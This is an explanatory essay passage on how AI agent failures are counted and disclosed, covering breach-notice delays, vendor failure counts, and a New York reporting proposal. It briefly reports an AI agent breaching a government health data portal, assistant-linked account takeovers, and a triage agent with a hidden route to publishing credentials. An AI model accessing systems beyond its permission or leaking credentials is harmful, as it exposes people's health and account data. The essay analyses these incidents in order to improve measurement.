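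Disclosure can also come late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anyone who counted such breaches in July or August would have missed it. If a government can be unaware of a breach in its own health system for about three months, a support agent's wrong answer about a delivery date may never be discovered.

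Breach notices have legal deadlines, but a company has to discover the breach first. Meta took about six weeks to discover the account takeovers. The count in its entry in Maine's register doesn't give an error rate, because the entry omits the number of password resets the assistant handled properly.

The vendor ChatSee has published a count of 10,000 AI failures, which would be 10% of 100,000 conversations but 0.01% of 100 million. The count also depends on what the company considers a failure, which could range from a clumsy sentence to a lost payment. A vendor may have a commercial reason to make failures look common, so the figure is better evidence that many kinds of failure occur than of how often they do.

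Incident collections are more useful for learning how errors happen. One well-documented case, such as Cline's, is enough to show that a triage agent can have a hidden route to publishing credentials. Other projects can check for the same route without knowing how common it is.

New York's proposal would require companies to produce some of the missing figures at least once a year. Each company would have to count the automated conversations that ended without a transfer to a human, and those in which the customer had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Suppose two companies both finish 80% of conversations without a transfer, but returning customers account for 10% of conversations at the first company and 35% at the second. The second company's agent is probably leaving more problems unsolved, which you couldn't tell from the 80% figure alone.

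The counts would still leave out customers who gave up. The draft's logs would record whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person corrected the charge.
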